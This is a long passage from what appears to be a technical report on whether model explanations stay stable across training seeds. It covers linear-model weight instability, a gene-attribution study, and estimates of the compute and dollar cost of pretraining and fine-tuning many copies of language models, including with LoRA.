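Laberge and colleagues applied their formula to the sale prices of 1,446 houses, which ranged from 50,000 to 500,000 dollars. They used fifteen numerical features, keeping only one of each strongly correlated pair, and fitted curves instead of straight lines to four of them. They accepted every model whose error was at most 200 dollars above that of the best model. In the best model, the lack of a garage was a clear reason for the cheapest house's low price. Among the other accepted models, it lowered the price in some but not in others. The house's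 overall quality and small ground floor lowered the price in every accepted model.

However, these models made different predictions. Their estimates for the cheapest house ranged from 40,000 to 83,000 dollars, so their explanations may differ partly because their predicted prices differ. A stability test excludes such cases by using only concordant inputs, on which the models make the same prediction. An auditor could do something similar for a linear model with very little computation by requiring a fixed prediction, because this restricts the ellipsoid to a flat slice, which is a smaller ellipsoid.

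### Where competing linear models come from

The penalty guarantees a single solution. Without it, two identical features could have weights of 0.6 and 0, or 0.3 and 0.3, or −1 and 1.6, and the predictions would be the same for every input. There is also no single solution when there are more features than training examples, as is common in genetics. The weights then depend on where training starts, so a linear model can fail a seed-based test. If some set of weights separates the two classes perfectly, the loss for logistic regression without a penalty has no minimum, because larger weights always reduce it a little more. The result then depends on when training stops.

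Even with a penalty, new training data produce new weights. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (Rayegan, Li and Menzies, 2026) reproduces an example from software engineering in which researchers used regression to predict the effort a project would need. They fitted the regression to each of 20 random samples containing 66% of the same dataset. The weights varied widely, and about six of them changed sign, so the same feature raised the estimated effort in some samples and lowered it in others. In many programs, one seed also decides which examples go into the training set, so a test that changes that seed changes the data and therefore a linear model's weights.

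Choosing fewer features can hide instability without removing it. In the correlated example above, dropping the second feature and refitting raises the loss by 0.76, which is within the margin of 1. The first weight rises to 0.58 and can now move by only 0.1 in either direction. The explanation looks much more stable, but only because dropping the feature rules out the competing explanations. Rayegan and colleagues found that feature selection made instability worse in their experiments, where a single feature could dominate once few remained. Those experiments used decision trees, so the finding may not carry over to linear models.

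### What EvoXplain found

The strength of the penalty can also change the explanation. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026) measured its effect on logistic regression. The paper revises a study first released in December 2025 as EvoXplain, which is also the name of its method. EvoXplain trains a model many times, averages each model's SHAP attributions over test cases near the decision boundary, and clusters the averages to see whether they form one group or several. For linear models trained on the same data, this amounts to comparing their weights, because the average distance of the test cases from the baseline is the same for every model.

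In an earlier version of the study, Bensmail applied the method to 569 breast tumours described by 30 measurements. Training a logistic regression repeatedly with a fixed penalty gave one group of explanations, as the mathematics predicts. When the penalty varied over several orders of magnitude, the clustering algorithm found two groups, one for strong penalties and one for weak ones. But the explanations changed smoothly between them, and a clustering algorithm can split continuous variation into two groups. The latest version describes a gradual transition rather than separate groups.

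In the latest version, Bensmail also fitted many more models, 10,000 logistic regressions that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity. They cover 100 penalty strengths on each of 100 splits of the patients into training and test sets. Accuracy averaged 98.4% and differed by only 0.21 percentage points between the models with the strongest and weakest penalties. Under the significance test of Bogaert and colleagues, models that far apart would count as equivalent on any test set smaller than about 14,000 patients.

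The explanations differed much more than the accuracies. The gene HMGCS2 was among the fifty most important in 73 of the 100 divisions when the penalty was strong, and in none when it was weak. Another gene, CCK, was in the top fifty in 2 divisions with a strong penalty and 87 with a weak one. Each division used the same patients for every penalty, so the penalty must have caused the difference.

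The gaps in accuracy are so small that they give little reason to prefer one penalty to another, although a developer could argue that choosing the most accurate setting is a normal part of training. Many researchers avoid the choice by averaging the explanations from a range of penalties. Bensmail simulated 350 researchers who did this and found that the centre of the range largely determined which single model the average resembled. With a conventional range, HMGCS2 was missing from all 50 simulated reports. Averaging therefore hid the disagreement from readers of the final list without settling it.

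Evidence other than accuracy may help in choosing between explanations. Bensmail checked twelve genes typical of strong penalties and twelve typical of weak ones against samples from 30 collection sites. Ten of the twelve strong-penalty genes differed between tumour and normal tissue in the same direction at most sites, compared with five of the weak-penalty genes. This is a reason to trust the strong-penalty explanations more, at least as biology, and nobody could have found it by looking at accuracy or changing the seed.

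A study of this size is practical only because each fit takes so little time. Fine-tuning CamemBERT once takes eight minutes, so 10,000 models would take 55 days on one processor. The fact that a linear model has a single solution shows only that the optimiser is stable, but an auditor has time to look for the other explanations that fit the data about as well.

These variations of a linear model leave out other kinds of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models with identical predictions give importance to different features in more than a third of cases. Linear models and models built from decision trees differed systematically, on every dataset and with two explanation methods. The paper argues that more data or better tuning would not remove this difference, because the two kinds of model represent a feature's contribution differently.

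## What does pretraining cost, and has it been repeated with different seeds?

Bensmail could fit 10,000 logistic regressions because fitting one from scratch takes moments. Pretraining a language model takes so much computing that auditors usually start every copy from the same downloaded model. Measuring how much the pretraining seed matters requires pretraining repeatedly with different seeds, which a few research groups have done with models much smaller than today's best.

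### The price of one run

At 6 FLOP per parameter per training token, the work depends only on the model's size and the amount of training text. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, convert FLOP into money with the formula

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The table below applies it to NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre processor with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The figures assume 30% utilisation and a price of $2 an hour. One GPU-hour then provides about 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly enough for the whole 200-copy test of the news-or-opinion classifier, excluding pretraining.

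| Model | Training tokens | FLOP | H100-hours | One run | 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million parameters | 262 billion | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 160 | $320 | $65,000 |
| 410 million parameters | 300 billion | 7.4 × 10²⁰ | 690 | $1,400 | $280,000 |
| 7 billion parameters | 210 billion | 8.8 × 10²¹ | 8,300 | $17,000 | $3.3 million |
| Grok 4 | not known | 5 × 10²⁶ | 246 million | $490 million | $98 billion |

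The smallest model is a version of BERT, an English-language forerunner of CamemBERT. Sellam and colleagues pretrained it for two million steps, each with 256 sequences of 512 tokens. One such run takes about 33,000 times as many FLOP as fine-tuning CamemBERT once, a much larger ratio than that between the 13 days and eight minutes that Bogaert and colleagues list. If each of the 200 copies needed its own pretraining, the whole test would take about 30,000 times as many FLOP.

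The first three costs are rough. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15 to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00, so the true costs could be a third lower or three times as high. Small models probably cost more than the table shows, because they don't use a large processor's full capacity. Sellam and colleagues needed 4.5 days on 16 of Google's TPU v2 chips, or 1,728 chip-hours, for each run. This is ten times the hours in the table, though those chips are much slower than an H100.

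Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run known to Epoch AI. Its hours and cost in the table are Epoch AI's estimates. The formula would give almost twice those values, because 246 million hours for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP implies a utilisation of 57%, well above the usual range. Either the hours or the FLOP count could be wrong, since both rest largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague.

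### Costs at the frontier

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them grows 3.5-fold a year. The cost grows more slowly because a dollar buys about 49% more chip performance each year, and 5 divided by 1.49 is about 3.4.

*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) is the source of an older, still cited estimate that costs grew 2.4-fold a year. It estimated hardware depreciation and energy for 45 models released since 2016, and projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. The newer estimate of 3.5-fold a year covers a different period, so it need not mean that growth has sped up. If costs have risen at that rate since Grok 4, the largest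 run passed a billion dollars early in 2026, and a frontier model from the middle of that year cost about $1.7 billion. These are projections from a trend, not disclosed costs.

A developer who repeats a run with a new seed doesn't have to repeat the research that led to it, which usually costs much more. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with total spending on computing for research and development. The final runs made up 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. By these figures, training a second copy of everything OpenAI released that year would have added about a tenth to its spending, and training 25 copies would have more than tripled it.

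The largest developers have enough processors to retrain older models many times. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a laboratory with the equivalent of a million H100s could simultaneously run dozens of trainings on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and OpenAI was using an estimated 1.7 million by the end of 2025. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, concludes that a single site could finish that many each month. So a developer could train 25 copies of a model of GPT-4's generation if it were willing to give up a month of other work.

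Training 200 copies of a frontier model, the number used in the news-or-opinion test, would be unaffordable. For Grok 4, it would cost $98 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate, it would take Anthropic almost two and a half years to spend $98 billion.

### Who has pretrained the same model more than once?

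For academic groups the limit comes much earlier. *Pythia* (2023) introduced a family of openly documented language models, with a single training run for each size. The paper explains that repeating the runs with 25 seeds would have been "ruinously expensive", at about $10 million. At the prices in the table, all ten sizes of the family, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, would now cost about $83,000 per seed, or $2 million for 25. (The 2023 estimate may also cover a second version of each model, which used training text without duplicates.)

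Two years later, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, repeated pretraining at the five smallest sizes with nine new seeds each, for 45 new runs. They stopped at 410 million parameters because their computing was limited. Nine runs at the next size, one billion parameters, would have taken about one and a half times as many FLOP as all 45 runs together.

For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues at Meta and several universities pretrained ten larger models, each with 7 billion parameters and the design of Meta's Llama 2. They changed only the seed for the initial weights and gave all ten the same text in the same order. At the table's prices, this would cost about $165,000. They did not release the models, so other researchers can't compute explanations for them.

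The largest released models pretrained with several seeds seem to be the Delphi models, from the open project Marin. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compares three seeds at each of eleven sizes, up to 9.7 billion parameters. It also uses models from *DataDecide* (2025), a project that pretrained small models on 25 collections of text to find out which works best.

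| Project | Largest model | Copies of it | Training tokens | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | 110 million parameters | 25 | 262 billion | yes |
| PolyPythias | 410 million | 10 | 300 billion | yes |
| DataDecide | 1 billion | 3 | up to 100 billion | yes |
| Madaan and colleagues | 7 billion | 10 | 210 billion | no |
| Delphi | 9.7 billion | 3 | up to 160 billion | yes |

The number of copies mostly falls as the models grow. Delphi's largest model has more parameters than those of Madaan and colleagues but probably took about the same computing per run, because it was trained on less text. Each of the two copies of OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, took roughly nine times as much computing and was trained on two trillion tokens. But Ravanbakhsh and colleagues group this pair with reruns that may also differ slightly in training recipe, so the two may differ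 in more than their seed.

All of these models are small by commercial standards, and some had little training for their size. Madaan and colleagues found that their ten models scored no better than guessing on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When they trained a larger model for longer, its score jumped only after about 800 billion tokens. The European Commission's example model has about half as many parameters as each of the ten, but it is trained on so much more text that its single run takes almost as many FLOP as all ten runs combined.

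Researchers still often train only once. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether language models learn better if they first train on artificial data. Because computing was limited, it reports single runs for its main experiments and three seeds for just one setting at 3 billion parameters. In that setting, most benefits held up with every seed, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. With only one seed, the researchers could have concluded either that the method harms grammar or that it helps.

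### Similar accuracy, different answers

The repeated runs generally reach similar accuracy. On HellaSwag, a test with about 10,000 questions on how a described situation continues, Madaan and colleagues' ten models averaged 70.08%, with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. Under Bogaert and colleagues' significance test, models could differ by about 0.9 points on a test of that size and still count as equivalent, so all ten would almost certainly qualify.

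Van der Wal and colleagues also found that accuracy was largely stable across seeds at each size. But they went on to compare the models' answers to individual questions, using a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of questions on which two models agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5 between the model with seed 0 and those with other seeds.

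If two models answer four-option questions and choose each option equally often, they would agree on 25% of the questions by chance. A kappa of 0.5 then means that they agree on 62.5% of the questions and differ on the other 37.5%. Models that disagree this often can still be equally accurate. If two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, the number that both get right can be anywhere from 20 to 60.

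Agreement between the models, measured by kappa, peaked at about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 steps, fell to 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. During those later steps, each model's answers became more like its own final ones, so the models were settling on different answers.

In two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, those with seeds 3 and 4, accuracy fell more than two standard deviations below the average and the loss jumped suddenly during training. None of the 40 runs at smaller sizes did this. In a stability test, such copies would probably fail the equivalence check, but only after the auditor had pretrained them. If one run in five failed, each usable copy would take the computing of 1.25 runs on average. Van der Wal and colleagues found early signs of trouble in statistics of the models' weights, which might let an auditor stop a bad run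 before it finishes.

### Do larger models agree more?

The disagreement might disappear in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models first became more alike, then less alike. Late in training, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smaller ones did not. Predictions converged faster and more reliably for function words, such as "the" and "of", than for content words.

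Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how fast disagreement between copies of a model shrinks as models grow. They combined the predictions of several copies and recorded how much lower the loss of the combined prediction was than the copies' average loss. This difference, which they call the spread, is zero if all copies make the same predictions. It was inversely proportional to a small power of model size. In the publicly released families whose copies differ only by seed, making a model ten times as large reduced the spread by roughly 27 to 37%. In the small models that the researchers trained themselves, the reduction was only about 17%. Delphi's largest model has 22 times as many parameters as its smallest and still has about half the spread.

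Larger models agree more across seeds, but the improvement is slow, and the data end just below 10 billion parameters. It would be risky to assume that the seed no longer matters in a frontier model.

### From accuracy to explanations

Copies of a model can have the same accuracy but give different answers, and they can also give the same answer for different reasons. The three copies of CamemBERT, which shared one pretrained model, all labelled one article correctly but gave high scores to different words. Copies that are pretrained separately have more opportunity to develop different ways of reaching the same label.

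There is also some evidence that explanations could be similar across seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read information such as parts of speech, names and sentiment from the models' internal numbers. The probes did about equally well whatever the seed, which suggests that models of the same size learn much the same things about language. But a probe only shows that a model contains some information, not whether the model uses it for a particular label, which is what an attribution depends on. Two copies may both represent quotation marks and political names, but one may rely on the quotation marks and the other on the names.

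Computing attributions for models with different pretraining seeds would settle this directly. But almost all published stability tests of language models, including those by Bogaert and colleagues and by Loncour and colleagues, vary only the fine-tuning seed.

### What a single pretrained model leaves out

Training more copies can't make up for this. Suppose that a word's attribution score varies for two independent reasons, with variance A from the pretraining seed and variance B from the fine-tuning seed. An auditor fine-tunes each of K pretrained models J times and averages the scores, to estimate what the whole training procedure typically produces. The variance of that average is

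A/K + B/(K·J)

If A and B are both 1, fine-tuning one pretrained model 200 times gives a variance of 1.005. Fine-tuning each of 25 pretrained models eight times, also 200 runs in total, gives 0.045. With a single pretrained model, K is 1, so more fine-tuning doesn't shrink the first term. The auditor also can't detect that term from the scores, because the scores of the 200 copies vary only by B.

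Nobody knows how large A is for explanations, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues have measured something similar for predictions. They trained small models of at most 170 million parameters, split the training of some of them partway through, and continued each branch with the remaining text in a different order. Their fitted formula for the share of the spread lost through common training is

0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

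Models that share the first half of their training show about 63% less spread than fully separate runs. If they share the first 90%, the formula predicts about 82% less. Freezing the shared model and training only small added matrices, a method called LoRA, reduced the spread further, to between a quarter and a half of that among ordinary branches from the same point.

Fine-tuned copies share all of their pretraining, so these results suggest that they differ much less than separately pretrained copies would. The comparison is imperfect because fine-tuning trains the model on a new task with a new, randomly initialised output layer, while the branches continued the original training. Differences in predictions also may not match differences in attributions. But if explanations follow a similar pattern to predictions, the low correlations among copies of CamemBERT understate how much the explanations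 of equally accurate models can differ.

Auditors can measure the variation from pretraining for a few models without pretraining any themselves, because Sellam and colleagues and the PolyPythias team have released copies pretrained with different seeds. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each of their 25 models five times per task to study accuracy. The same design would work for attributions and would take no more fine-tuning than an ordinary test with 125 copies. But its results would apply to BERT, and most models that companies use today exist in only one pretrained copy. For those, a stability test measures only the variation from fine-tuning.

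## What does it cost to fine-tune many copies of one language model?

Fine-tuning takes so much less computing than pretraining that an auditor can repeat it hundreds of times, even with models much larger than CamemBERT. For a dataset the size of the news-or-opinion corpus, fine-tuning 200 copies of a model with 70 billion parameters would cost about $1,000 to $5,000 at late 2026 prices. The total grows in proportion to the number of copies, so any added expense in one fine-tuning is repeated for every copy. Large models also need a lot of memory to fine-tune, though LoRA greatly reduces the amount.

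### What full fine-tuning keeps in memory

Running a model requires storing its weights, usually in 2 bytes each. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so it also requires storing each weight's gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. Adam, the most common training algorithm, also stores two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set the size of the next adjustment.

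At 4 bytes per number, the weight, its gradient and the two averages take 16 bytes. Many developers speed up training by calculating with 2-byte weights and gradients. They also keep a 4-byte copy of each weight so that rounding doesn't erase small adjustments, which brings the total back to 16 bytes.

CamemBERT therefore needs about 1.8 gigabytes of memory, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 128, and one with 70 billion needs 1,120. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the 8-billion-parameter model needs at least two H100s and the 70-billion-parameter model at least fourteen. Training also needs memory for intermediate results from the forward pass, which the backward pass reuses. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the same model.

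These extra processors add little to the GPU-hours, because fourteen of them finish the job in roughly a fourteenth of the time. But the auditor has to rent them all at once, with fast connections between them, and can't run one machine for longer instead.

### What LoRA changes

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and adds the product of two small matrices, B and A:

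W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a constant. Suppose W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. Together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. Only the numbers in A and B need gradients and running averages, and the frozen weights take 2 bytes each, so a model with 8 billion parameters fits on one H100.

Matrix A starts with random values and matrix B with zeros, so every copy initially behaves exactly like the pretrained model. The copies diverge during training because their different seeds produce different starting values of A and a different order of training examples. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, set the seed before building the model, so their copies differed in both respects.

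LoRA also saves arithmetic. For a matrix with N rows and columns, the forward pass takes N² multiplications and additions per token. The backward pass takes N² to carry the error back to the previous layer and another N² to compute the gradient of W. LoRA doesn't need that gradient, but the adapter adds 6NR operations, where R is its rank. Compared with full fine-tuning, the work is

(2N² + 6NR) / 3N² = 2/3 + 2R/N

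When N is 4,096, this is 67% for a rank of 16 and 79% for a rank of 256. The saving disappears when the rank reaches a sixth of N.

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) states that LoRA increases the number of operations in both training and use. LoRA does add work to the forward pass, but whether training as a whole takes more or less work depends on whether the software skips computing the gradients of the frozen weights, as Thinking Machines Lab's calculation assumes. *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) warns that fewer operations don't always mean less time, probably because processors handle many small matrices less efficiently than a few large ones.

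LoRA may also need more training steps. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 56% more steps to learn the same task with LoRA at rank 8 than with full fine-tuning, and 13% more at rank 64. Total computing was only 5% lower at rank 8 and 15% lower at rank 64. These figures are rough because each comes from a single seed, but it seems safer to treat a third as the most computing that LoRA can save. Its main advantage is that it uses less memory.

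### Are LoRA copies a fair substitute?

Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, as long as the adapters covered all the layers and had enough parameters for the information in the data. Adapters for the news-or-opinion task easily have enough parameters. A label with two equally common values carries one bit, so 8,000 labels carry 8,000 bits, and even rank-1 adapters for Llama 3.1 8B have about 3 million parameters.

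Fine-tuning methods that reach equal accuracy may not produce equally varied explanations, however. In the experiments by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, the predictions of LoRA copies differed much less than those of ordinary training branches. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* also describes evidence that LoRA keeps a model closer to its pretrained behaviour. If a company fully fine-tuned its model, an auditor who tests LoRA copies may therefore overestimate how stable the model's explanations are. The copies should be made with the same method as the deployed model, even if another method takes less computing.

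### 200 copies at three sizes

Fine-tuning each copy takes two passes through the news-or-opinion training articles, or about 8.5 million tokens. The table uses the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token for full fine-tuning and 4 for LoRA. It assumes 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, $2.74 per GPU-hour and LoRA of rank 16 on all layers.

| | 110 million parameters | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
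| Memory, full fine-tuning | 1.8 GB | 128 GB | 1,120 GB |
| Memory, LoRA | 0.3 GB | 17 GB | 143 GB |
| FLOP for one copy, full | 5.6 × 10¹⁵ | 4.1 × 10¹⁷ | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| GPU-hours for 200 copies, full | 0.8 | 57 | 496 |
| GPU-hours for 200 copies, LoRA | 0.5 | 38 | 331 |
| Cost of 200 copies, full | $2 | $155 | $1,360 |
| Cost of 200 copies, LoRA | $1 | $104 | $910 |
| Storage for 200 copies, full | 44 GB | 3.2 TB | 28 TB |
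| Storage for 200 copies, LoRA | 1 GB | 17 GB | 83 GB |

The memory figures leave out intermediate results, and the storage figures are based on 2 bytes per parameter. Checking every copy's accuracy on the 1,000 test articles would add about 2% to the GPU-hours of full fine-tuning.

The assumed speed, 40% of an H100's peak, is optimistic, since Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% for fine-tuning. At 15%, each run would take 2.7 times as long, or about 1,340 hours for 200 fully fine-tuned copies of the largest model. The estimate for the smallest model is even more optimistic, because such a model can't use an H100's full capacity. At the speed that Bogaert and colleagues measured on their slower processor, 200 copies take about 27 hours. Even that many hours on an H100 would cost only $73.

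The price of $2.74 an hour is the transaction price in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), which reported on the market in mid-October. The median advertised price was $3.53. Both are well above the $2 assumed for the pretraining costs. Later reports disagree about the trend. In late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported a weekly rise for the H100, while The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of chips.

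At the lowest utilisation and the advertised price, 200 fully fine-tuned copies would cost about $540 at 8 billion parameters and $4,700 at 70 billion. A regulator, a university or a large company can afford that. With LoRA, they could even afford to fine-tune a model with a trillion parameters. If every parameter took part in processing every token, 200 copies would take about 4,700 hours and cost $13,000 at the table's speed and price. The auditor would need at least 25 H100s just to hold the frozen weights.

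Storage is easier to manage. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites an adapter with 37.7 million parameters for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. At 2 bytes per parameter, the adapter takes 75 megabytes and the model 350 gigabytes. An auditor who prefers full fine-tuning can avoid storing 28 terabytes by training one copy, computing its labels and explanations, and deleting it before starting the next. But explaining another text later would mean training all the copies again.

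A single server can also hold one frozen model and run many adapters on it, and *PLoRA* (2025) proposes training several adapters at the same time. This should suit a stability test well, since all its copies start from the same frozen weights.

Anyone renting processors for such a test should use only one type. Chen and colleagues graphed which internal features of a model are active together and compared these graphs between copies. Rebuilding a graph on a different type of processor changed it about as much as switching seeds did. Their graphs keep only the 10,000 strongest connections, so rounding differences can change which connections are included. Attributions may be less sensitive, but mixed hardware could still create differences that an auditor would wrongly blame on the seed.

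### What makes the copies expensive

The example is affordable mainly because the dataset is small. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens takes 118 times as much computing as on 8.5 million, so at the table's speed and price, 200 fully fine-tuned copies would cost about $18,000 at 8 billion parameters and $160,000 at 70 billion. Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, with a dataset of about 100,000 hospital records. Fine-tuning one copy took 3.5 hours, so 200 would have taken 29 days.

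A large dataset can also exceed what a small adapter can store. Thinking Machines Lab cites research that found models can store about 2 bits per parameter, and estimates that typical training text contains about 1 bit of information per token. By that estimate, an 8-billion-parameter model would need adapters with a rank of nearly 200 to learn to predict a billion tokens of text. This rank is an upper limit, because the estimate assumes that the model memorises the text.

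Searching for good settings can take more computing than training the copies. *PLoRA* lists four settings that developers adjust for LoRA: the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), the batch size, the rank and a scaling factor. Trying every combination of four values for each setting takes 256 runs, compared with 200 to train the copies. If the auditor searches once and uses the result for every seed, the search slightly more than doubles the cost. Repeating the search for each seed would take 51,200 runs and cost about $26,500 for a model with 8 billion parameters.

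Bogaert and colleagues searched for settings only once, with seed 0. This saves computation, but the chosen settings may suit seed 0 better than other seeds, which could lower the accuracy of some copies and make them fail the equivalence test. A test based on a single search also doesn't match the procedure of a company that searches again every time it retrains its model.

An auditor who knows the developer's settings doesn't need to search for them. Otherwise, searching over the learning rate alone may be enough. Thinking Machines Lab tested 14 models and found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning. The best LoRA rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* cites research in which LoRA was more sensitive than full fine-tuning to its settings, especially the learning rate, so using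 the tenfold rule without checking it would be risky.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, takes much more computing. The model first has to write the answers it learns from, often many for each problem. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, or about 320,000 in all. Writing an answer takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and full training on it takes another 6. If each answer has 1,000 tokens, the total is about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

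Processors also work less efficiently in reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu give a utilisation of 5 to 20% in one place and 1 to 10% in another. At 10%, a single run would take about 58 hours, about as long as training all 200 copies in the example. Training 200 copies this way would cost about $32,000. The largest projects would cost much more. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, was trained on 5.3 million answers, almost 17 times as many as the run described here.

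Only the owner can test some models this way, however much an outside auditor is willing to spend. Without the weights, an auditor can fine-tune a model only if its owner offers fine-tuning as a service. The service would also have to let customers choose the seed, or at least change it automatically for each run. If it always used the same seed, the copies could come out nearly identical and make the explanations look stable.

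### How many copies have researchers trained?

Most published studies of larger models use far fewer than 200 copies.

| Study | Model | Parameters | Copies per recipe | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogaert and colleagues | CamemBERT | 110 million | 200 | seed |
| Loncour and colleagues | CamemBERT or RoBERTa | 110 to 125 million | 200 | seed |
| Hamman and colleagues | T0 | 3 or 11 billion, depending on the version | 40, or 100 in one test | seed |
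| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 4 | seed |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 4 | seed |
| Manchingal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B | 7 to 9 billion | 5 | settings and training sample |

The last row refers to *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026), in which Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin deliberately gave their five adapters different ranks, learning rates and samples of the training data. These adapters therefore don't count as copies for a stability test. Chen and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning six times on the smaller Qwen model, but the runs varied in length and one used a different reward.

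### Does cost explain the small numbers?

The studies fine-tuned on different amounts of text, so the number of copies alone doesn't show how much computing each study used. If every copy trained on the same amount, the numbers would roughly fit a fixed computing budget, because the computing needed for 200 copies at 110 million parameters is enough for 13 at 1.7 billion or about 3 at 8 billion. But Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on only 900 examples, in 29 steps. If each example has 1,000 tokens and is used once, a run at 1.7 billion parameters takes 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, about as much as fine-tuning CamemBERT once.

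Even at 15% utilisation, an H100 would finish 200 such runs in a little over two hours, or about eleven hours for the model with 8 billion parameters. Training time therefore can't explain why Chen and colleagues stopped at four runs. They mainly wanted to know whether fine-tuning changes a model's internal graph more than a new seed does. The difference was large enough to see with four runs, although they point out that so few runs can't give strong statistical evidence.

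Manchingal and colleagues had other reasons to use few adapters. Their system passes every question through all five, so each extra adapter adds computing to every answer, not just to training. The system commits to an answer only if the lowest probability any adapter gives that answer is above the highest probability any adapter gives each alternative. Adding adapters can only widen the range of probabilities for each answer, so a system with 200 adapters would commit to an answer less often.

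Hamman and colleagues write that they limited themselves to 40 copies because training more was too expensive. They fine-tuned language models on tables, writing each row out as sentences, and used six datasets with three training-set sizes each. For T0 with a single fine-tuning method, this makes 18 combinations and 720 fine-tunings, more than three times as many as Bogaert and colleagues needed for one task. They could have used the same computing to train several hundred copies for one combination.

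Cost explains some of the decline, but the purpose of each study probably matters more. Hamman and colleagues compared predictions across copies, Chen and colleagues compared internal graphs, and Manchingal and colleagues compared the probabilities of answers. None of these studies of larger models compared attributions. A researcher running a full stability test on a model with 8 billion parameters could train the copies for a few hundred dollars, but would also have to pay to explain their predictions.

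## What does it cost to explain one prediction?

Depending on the explanation method, explaining one prediction of a language model can take anywhere from a single forward and backward pass through the model to more passes than any computer could finish. A linear model needs only a subtraction and a multiplication per feature, so the choice of method hardly affects the amount of computation. For a language model, the explanations in a stability test can cost $40 with one method and $400,000 with another.

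A useful unit is the call, meaning one forward pass over one text. A forward and a backward pass together count as three calls. (Explaining a prediction doesn't change the weights, so software that skips the gradients of the weights can bring this down to two.)

### One pass forward and one back

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. One backward pass computes a gradient for each number, which measures how much the output would change if that number changed slightly. Input × gradient multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the products for each token to get the token's score. The same backward pass is used for all the tokens, so a long text needs no more passes than a short one.

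Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bogaert and colleagues used, also makes one backward pass through the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, notes that one version of relevance propagation gives the same scores as input × gradient in a simple kind of network.

Gradients describe only the effect of small changes, so they can mislead when the model is already confident. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as a feature x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so input × gradient gives the feature a score of 0, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

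### Integrated gradients

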